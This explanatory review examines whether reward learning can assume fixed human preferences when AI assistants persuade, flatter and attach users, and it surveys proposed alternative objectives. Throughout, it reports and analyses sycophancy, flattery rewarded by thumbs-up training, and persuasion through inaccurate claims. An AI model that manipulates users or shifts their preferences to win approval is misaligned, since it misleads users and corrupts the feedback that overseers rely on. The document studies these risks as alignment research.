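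A company that compares two or three versions every few months selects much less intensely than an algorithm that compares 20 models every ten steps. But selection can still matter over many generations, because it favours errors in one direction, those that make users easier to please. In the recursion with r = 0.9, random one-point errors built up to a typical error of 2.3 points, while one-point errors that always had the same sign built up to 10 points.

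## Does growing persuasive power make the assumption worse?

How much of one model's error passes to the next depends partly on how far the model can change people's minds. Models have become better at this. The argument that this makes the stationary-preference assumption more harmful has three steps. A more persuasive model moves each person further, the movements point the same way across many people, and the changed preferences show up in later ratings. As a rough product,

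$$\text{change in the average rating} = f \times s \times u \times k \times c$$

Here f is the share of ratings that come from people the model has influenced, and s is how far it moves each of them at first. The factor u measures how far the movements agree in direction, from 0 if they cancel out to 1 if everyone moves the same way. The factor k is the fraction of the change that remains when people give their ratings, and c is how strongly that remaining change affects their judgements of AI answers. Greater persuasive power raises s, but if any other factor is close to zero, the ratings still hardly change.

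### How far one conversation moves people

In 2024, AI was still less persuasive than humans in OpenAI's tests of spoken conversation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that talking to the model affected people's hypothetical party preferences 65% as much as talking to a human did. A week later, the model's measured effect was only 0.8%.

Two years later, AI beat expert humans in typed conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person trying to raise that rating. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters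 by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Coaching with the same AI increased the debaters' effect to 9.7 points.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

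Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already studied what makes a model more persuasive, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from 100 times the compute. The developer's post-training therefore seems to matter more than size. Instructions also helped, and the most effective of the eight tested was to supply facts and evidence.

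Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The value of tailoring is therefore still disputed.

Researchers in one of the 2025 experiments used a method close to reward learning. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's belief. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points and of commercial models by 0.6 points. A small version of Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Few developers would deliberately reward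 a model for changing users' minds, but training on users' later approval can do so by accident, as the experiments with simulated users showed.

### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, the team contacted participants again after five to ten months, usually ten. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

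The effect on behaviour faded as well. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. When the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

The average rating would shift by 1.9 points if every rater had taken part in one of these political conversations ten months earlier, all of them had moved the same way, and each point of changed opinion moved the ratings by a full point. That is less than the Arena limit of about 3 points a year for relative judgements. More persuasive models wouldn't increase this shift by much. The 2025 estimate implies that 100 times more compute would add 3.2 points at first, and if 14% of that lasted, less than half a point would remain after ten months.

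Repeated conversations could matter more. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so the surviving 14% suggests that some of the change is durable (though the two follow-ups involved different models and participants). If the effects added up, ten conversations that each left 1.9 points would leave 19, but they may well not add up, because people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

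### Do people move in the same direction?

In both sets of persuasion experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue. A public assistant usually has no such instruction. If one user asks it for the case for a new tax, another asks for the case against, and both are convinced, the average opinion stays where it was. A company could instruct its assistant to favour one side, or training could bias the assistant toward one, but experiments that assign the side can't show how common either is.

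Flattery may also drive opinions apart, because an assistant that agrees with everyone pushes each person further towards what they already thought. But these people may all come to expect agreement from an assistant, and in that respect become more alike. The argument from persuasion is therefore more plausible for what people want from AI than for their politics.

Assistants from different companies also share habits of speech. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If rival assistants all become warmer, they push users in the same direction whichever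 one users choose.

### What changes over weeks of use

Four randomised trials followed people through repeated conversations. Kirk and colleagues made Llama 3.1, an open model, warmer or colder by altering its internal activations. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and a separate group had only one session.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT daily about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compares sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o over 12 sessions of personal advice, and includes a group that used none of them.

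The shortest of the four trials, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested personalisation. Participants received five days of relationship advice from a model that remembered their earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one with neither memory nor profile.

| Trial | People and length | What changed | What showed no clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
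| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks; 1,506 for one session | Intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher (out of 100) with warm versions than with cold ones | Emotional and social health |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 for 28 days | Share who would choose AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% | The same share among people given non-personal topics |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for 3 weeks | Preference for friends and family over AI as advisers was 0.37 points weaker (on a 7-point scale) with sycophantic than with neutral AI | Intellectual humility; time spent with others |
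| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for 5 days | Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session in all groups | Effect of personalisation on closeness |

The month with ChatGPT produced the clearest shift in what people wanted. The share who would take a personal issue to AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues assigned the topics at random, so the content of the conversations probably caused the difference. However, the answers are self-reports, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis. Many of the others had missed daily tasks or surveys.

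The same team also ran two experiments in which participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to AI chose it for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The team concludes that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the group sizes in the paper imply that 68% of the AI group and 62% of the other group had chosen AI before the conversation. The share choosing AI rose by about 2 points after a conversation with AI and fell by about 17 after one with a stranger. The question changed slightly between the two occasions, but most of the gap seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to strangers.

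The effects of sycophancy were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and showed little sign of growing. The shift towards AI as an adviser appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

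Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that repetition matters. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, whereas four weeks of sessions did. The comparison is imperfect because the team didn't randomly assign people to one session or many. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with a more effusive one, so strengthening a trait doesn't always increase its influence.

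The trials found different trends in people's feelings towards an assistant. Over five days, Akbulut and colleagues' participants felt closer to the model each day and found it more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions over three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the sense of connection and understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the different results. Akbulut and colleagues also had no group without AI, so some of the increase they found could come from people getting used to the study.

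Personalisation did little in either trial that tested it. Kirk and colleagues gave some models access to earlier conversations, but this did not change how engaging or likeable people found them. In the five-day trial, participants with personalised models were at first less inclined to take the advice. The 2025 persuasion experiments also found that tailoring had only a small effect. These results suggest that developers should worry more about habits an assistant shows to everyone than about arguments it designs for one person.

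### Do the changes reach the ratings?

No participants in these trials were asked to choose between the same two AI answers before and after weeks of use. The trials mostly measured beliefs, attachment or willingness to use AI at all. In the OpenAI study, the share of people who would discuss a personal issue with AI rose by 6.5 points in a month, about 26 times the fastest monthly drift in relative judgements consistent with the 2024 Arena data. But someone who now takes her problems to ChatGPT instead of her sister may still prefer the same one of two ChatGPT answers as before. Similarly, if AI persuades someone to support a housing policy, they might rate answers about housing differently, but probably not answers about vaccines or code.

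The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after every session. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, because ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones. At that pace, the lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions, and that difference did not change significantly over the month.

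A shrinking gap is a more serious problem for a Bradley-Terry reward model than a general rise in standards. A developer that asked new users which style was more engaging would give warmth too much weight for regular users. Asking which was more helpful would largely avoid this. The evidence is indirect because each participant rated only one version, so the gap compares different people's scores.

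The direction of the change also fits poorly with the argument from persuasion. Exposure made people like the warm style less, so new ratings from regular users would push the next model away from it. This corresponds to a negative r in the model of feedback between generations. Yet the same participants became more interested in AI companionship. A developer that rewarded return visits could therefore make its assistant warmer, while one that used regular users' ratings of how engaging the assistant is would have less reason to.

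The effect also depends on who gives the ratings. Paid raters usually judge brief exchanges, while users who press a thumbs-up button may have talked to the assistant for months. Paid raters also use chatbots in their own time. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily.

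Suppose regular use of this kind makes people ten percentage points more likely to choose a warm answer. If the 12% who use AI this way at least weekly give 12% of the ratings, the overall share choosing the warm answer rises by 1.2 points. If the developer instead relies on thumbs-ups and these people give half of them, approval of warm answers could rise by about 5 points. Growing influence is therefore a greater concern for companies that train on their own users' reactions than for those that hire a broad sample of raters.

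Trials of volunteers may give misleading results on all of this. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users. They also criticise alignment research for concentrating on risks visible at a single moment, and call for datasets that follow conversations over long periods.

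### Approval without changed preferences

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The update's flattery can be explained without assuming that AI changed what people want. The ratings that shaped the update came from before its release, so the new version's flattery can't have caused them. A simpler explanation is that people already liked agreement and training rewarded the model for it. A reward model that tracked changing preferences perfectly could still have rewarded flattery.

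In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the appeal of flattery directly by having 500 people exchange three rounds of messages with each of three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The comparison took nine rounds of messages, so participants had little time to acquire a new taste.

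Persuasive answers can win approval in a similar way. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their 2026 conversations and found that participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. How much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). A rater who values accuracy as much as ever may therefore choose the less accurate answer because it contains more claims.

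Growing persuasive power can make ratings less reliable even when raters' preferences stay fixed. Discounting old ratings wouldn't help, because the latest raters are just as easy to mislead. The developer would need to check the model's claims, or give raters the time and tools to do so.

### Changes that people would endorse

Some of the changes in these studies look like ordinary learning. After five minutes with AI, participants in Shi and colleagues' short experiments rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Those who had wanted to talk to a human now rated it about as highly as those who had chosen AI did at the start. They had underestimated it, and most people would trust their judgement more after the conversation, so a developer that used only their first opinions would be relying on an underestimate.

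Persuasion with true evidence can also be learning. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, so researchers can't tell from the size of a shift whether the person would stand by it. They could correct the false claims and ask people for their opinions again. Any change that disappeared would have depended on the errors, and there would be little reason to train the next model on it.

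This test doesn't help when the assistant has changed someone without telling her anything false. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants grew more attached to the model while liking it less. The team estimates that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more developed this pattern. The warm versions didn't measurably improve people's emotional or social health. A participant might still say she was glad of the attachment, but she would be judging it by the preferences that a month of conversations had given her.

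## What could replace the assumption, and would it do better?

Even where assuming fixed preferences does harm, a developer should drop the assumption only for something better. Some proposed replacements keep the reward fixed within each round of training but update it more often or more selectively. Others account for changes in preferences in the training objective itself, which requires deciding which of a person's preferences count.

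### Updating a fixed reward

The table lists four modest changes. Each can be added to an ordinary reward-learning pipeline.

| Change | What it needs | Drift it handles |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings each round | Raters and money, every round | Outside drift, up to the last rating |
| Less weight on old ratings | Dates, and an idea of how fast preferences change | Drift during the labelling window |
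| Frozen reference pairs | Repeated ratings of saved answers | Changes in standards that affect all answers alike |
| A reward model that adapts to recent examples | A few recent choices from the person concerned | Changes in one person, or in who is rating |

Collecting new ratings is the simplest remedy because it requires no new method, but it doesn't necessarily undo reward lock-in. In the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues, a developer who retrains on new ratings after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist will learn that he wants more conspiracy theories.

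Adaptive reward models are meant to avoid retraining. The one in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* takes a handful of a person's choices and a new pair of options, and predicts which option she will pick. It infers her preferences from the examples without changing its weights, much as a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

The team proves that a simple version, a one-layer transformer, can fail at this even with unlimited examples. It uses a fixed linear rule to turn the average of a person's choices into a prediction, but the true relationship is curved. The paper presents the result as a limit of binary choices in general, but the proof covers only this architecture. Ordinary logistic regression, fitted from scratch to the same choices, would recover the weights in a Bradley-Terry model if the comparisons were numerous and varied enough.

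The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Write u for the reward gap between two options, z for the choice (+1 or −1) and t for the time it took. In the model of decision-making that the team uses,

$$u = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Decision times add little when preferences are mild. A reward gap of 0.85 produces a 70 to 30 split, and the formula implies that decisions at that gap take only about 6% less time than when the rater is indifferent. Differences in how fast people read two chatbot answers could easily hide an effect that small.

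In simulations with raters unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of a version built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 69% to 88%. The team also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from people it had not trained on, the model predicted 63% of further choices correctly without response times and 71% with them. The experiments didn't test preference drift, because they tested the model on new people rather than on the same people at a later date. The team acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect in practice.

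Even a perfect adaptive reward model would update only the scores. A language model trained on the earlier scores keeps writing the same kind of answer until the developer either retrains it or has it write several answers and uses the new scores to pick one.

None of the four changes can show whether a person endorses the way her preferences shifted. Suppose two users have both come to prefer short answers about vaccines. One checked the long answers and found mistakes in them. The other has an assistant that kept hinting that only anxious people want the details. Their latest choices are identical, so new ratings, discounting and an adaptive model would treat them the same way. Frozen reference pairs would show how much their judgements had moved, but not why. Ratings from people who haven't used the assistant could help separate the assistant's influence from outside drift, but the first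 user's assistant influenced her too, and she has good reason to stand by the result.

### Eight rules for choosing whose preferences count

In the dynamic-reward model, a system's actions can change the person as well as the world, so a developer has to choose which of the person's preferences to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing this. The table shows what the best policy under each rule does in three of their examples: Bob before his conversion, Derek before he becomes a poet, which he longs to do but would hate, and a news reader who still trusts the site. Where several policies tie, the table gives the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

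| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Shows theories | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Shows theories | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
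| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Privileged | One set chosen in advance | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
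| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Three of the rules rely on preferences that people have during or after the interaction. Real-time reward is based on the idea that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, but it makes converting Bob worthwhile over three or more steps. Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, and it creates an even stronger incentive for influence because the objections of Bob's earlier self don't count. Converting him is worthwhile in a single step, because his new self scores that step at 100, while his natural self gives only 10 points for being left alone.

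Myopic reward removes the incentive to influence someone now for reward later. But a myopic system still chooses clickbait, and if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him those theories. It also can't do anything that requires planning ahead.

Initial reward, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward are meant to keep the system's influence out of the scoring. Initial reward freezes the person's starting preferences, which risks lock-in. Natural shifts uses the preferences she would have developed on her own, so she can still change her mind. However, Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so by this rule the assistant should still make him a poet. The developer also has to estimate preferences that nobody observes.

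Constrained real-time reward goes further and allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. That rules out most of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. It also preserves the default's effect on preferences, whether good or bad. Carroll and colleagues assume that the news site would show ordinary news by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the rule would require the system to leave readers as disillusioned as the clickbait would have made them.

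Privileged reward uses one set of preferences that the developer considers correct, such as those a person would have without her biases. It works well if the developer chooses well. If the developer chooses Derek's ambition, the system makes him an unhappy poet, but if the developer chooses the preferences he would have as a poet, it leaves him alone.

### Requiring every possible self to benefit

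The last rule tries to avoid choosing. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if the person would score it at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

EU_θ is the expected total reward when every step is scored using preferences θ, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy could produce. Among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues choose one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

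ParetoUD allows influence when all the possible selves welcome the outcome. It also avoids a problem with real-time reward, which adds natural Bob's points to converted Bob's as if both used the same scale. ParetoUD only compares each self's score for the system with that self's score for inaction.

But a single objection is enough to forbid a policy. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 points below doing nothing, so the system may never show him one. The converted Bob can also block policies that natural Bob would like. Suppose the system could send Bob reliable news. If natural Bob scores the news at 20 and inaction at 10, but the converted Bob would score them at −150 and −100, the rule forbids the news. Bob isn't a conspiracy theorist and may never become one, but the converted Bob is in Θ because the system could make him one. A system that is better at changing people therefore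 needs the approval of more possible selves.

ParetoUD selects the default in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. In one of these, a personal trainer has to leave Diana on the couch because, when tired, she objects to being nudged.

The fifth example, which they admit is rather implausible, shows that the rule can also permit too much. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD selects this policy because every possible Charlie scores it at least as high as inaction. Yet Charlie ends up less satisfied, even though he now drinks the amount he originally wanted. The anxious Charlie rates his new situation −5, whereas the original Charlie rated his old one −1.

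Applying any of this to a real assistant would also require knowing what counts as doing nothing, which preferences people could come to have, and how people move between those preferences. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn the last two by studying many people in different cognitive states, assuming that people in the same state have the same reward function. The closest existing work they know of used simulated users.

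### Treating change as discovery

Choosing between earlier and later preferences would be easier if people's underlying preferences never changed and people only discovered what they had wanted all along. The system could then aim for a person's informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew more or had thought longer. This would keep the target fixed and treat her changing ratings as progress towards it.

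Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept this as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). It works for the vaccine reader who turned against long answers after finding mistakes in them, because her later preference rests on better information. A developer can approximate it by correcting false claims before asking for ratings, or by asking people to rate advice again once they know how it turned out.

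They object that some preference changes don't come from learning anything new. People's preferences drift, and people also change them on purpose, for example by practising an art form until they appreciate it, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so "what she would want if she knew more" doesn't determine which to follow. For example, someone who has stopped liking long answers may have learned nothing that makes her old taste a mistake.

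Averaging over a person's past, present and future preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes her one person.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a practical difficulty. To infer informed preferences from ordinary ratings, a developer needs an accurate model of people's biases, but can't distinguish bias from preference using choices alone. The alternative is to put raters in a position to judge without bias, but on some philosophers' accounts, an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

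Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather train a general assistant to meet a standard of good assistance. By that standard, an assistant should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help her make hard choices without making them for her, and let her values develop without manipulating or restricting them. They point out that raters in projects such as InstructGPT already judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally enjoy it.

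On this view, the stationary-preference assumption is weaker, because only raters' standards need to stay stable, not their tastes. A rater can lose her taste for long answers and still recognise an accurate one. But standards also drift. On Chatbot Arena, voters' idea of an acceptable answer changed faster than their choice between two models. Even if a standard forbids manipulation, someone must still decide which changes count as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle such questions collectively.

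### Limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence as unavoidable and propose to regulate it. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, and argue that people partly form them by interacting with technology. The system would maximise an estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

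- Its effects should not set the layers too strongly against each other.
- The person should not regret the outcome too much when she looks back.
- Its influence on her preferences should stay within a limit.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint is the most direct replacement for the assumption that preferences don't move. Let Δ_t be the distance at time t between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The constraint is

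$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

where B is a budget for the whole period and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any moment. The baseline could be no intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor.

As written, the formula has two weaknesses. It compares average preferences, so it would register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push a user to either political extreme. It also adds up the gap at every step, so even a small lasting change eventually exhausts the budget. If an exercise app permanently shifts someone's preferences by 0.1, a budget of 1 lasts ten steps, even if they welcome the change.

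The fourth constraint could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight rules can't do because the two cases are mathematically identical. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences, and the theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. The constraint wouldn't help against influence that involves no falsehood, such as the attachment some people form to a warm chatbot. The test of regret might not help either, because it relies on the person's final preferences, and by then she may be content with whatever the system has done to her.

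Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. The paper contains no experiment and doesn't specify how to represent the layers, how to measure conflict and factual error, which baseline to use, or where to set the limits. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, but their own framework could be just as strict or allow almost anything, depending on those choices. They call the framework a starting point for further work.

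### Would any of them do better?

The strongest argument for keeping the assumption as a default is that no complete replacement has produced a better assistant for real people. Discounting and adaptive reward models have improved predictions in experiments, but both are refinements of ordinary reward learning. The proposals that account for influence on preferences require facts about people that nobody has measured, and some of them forbid useful help in simple examples. These proposals also leave room for simpler methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat preferences as static over fairly short periods if the wider social setting doesn't matter. Kanwal and Tran say that simpler models may be adequate for systems whose influence is limited and brief.

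Abandoning the assumption would also change less of the mathematics than it might seem. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a developer has chosen a rule for scoring whole interactions, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can represent the problem if its state includes the history so far. A developer can therefore still optimise a fixed reward when preferences change. The hard part is choosing the scoring rule, a choice that ordinary reward learning leaves implicit.

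The implicit choice of which preferences to serve also depends on the training set-up. A developer that uses paid raters' comparisons from January serves different preferences from one that adds up thumbs-ups during long conversations, though both could say that they train on human preferences and assume them to be fixed. A system that changes people will do so even if its developer doesn't model the change. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring this influence to "fairness through unawareness", the attempt to make an algorithm fair by withholding attributes such as race, which fails when other data reveal them.

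The default is therefore much easier to defend as a method of calculation than as an answer to whose preferences count. A developer can keep the calculation and still record who gave the ratings, when, and how much they had already used the system. The developer can also state which changes in users it would regard as a failure. For Diana's trainer, that means deciding in advance whether Diana should be able to switch off the nudges when she is tired, or only once she has some energy.
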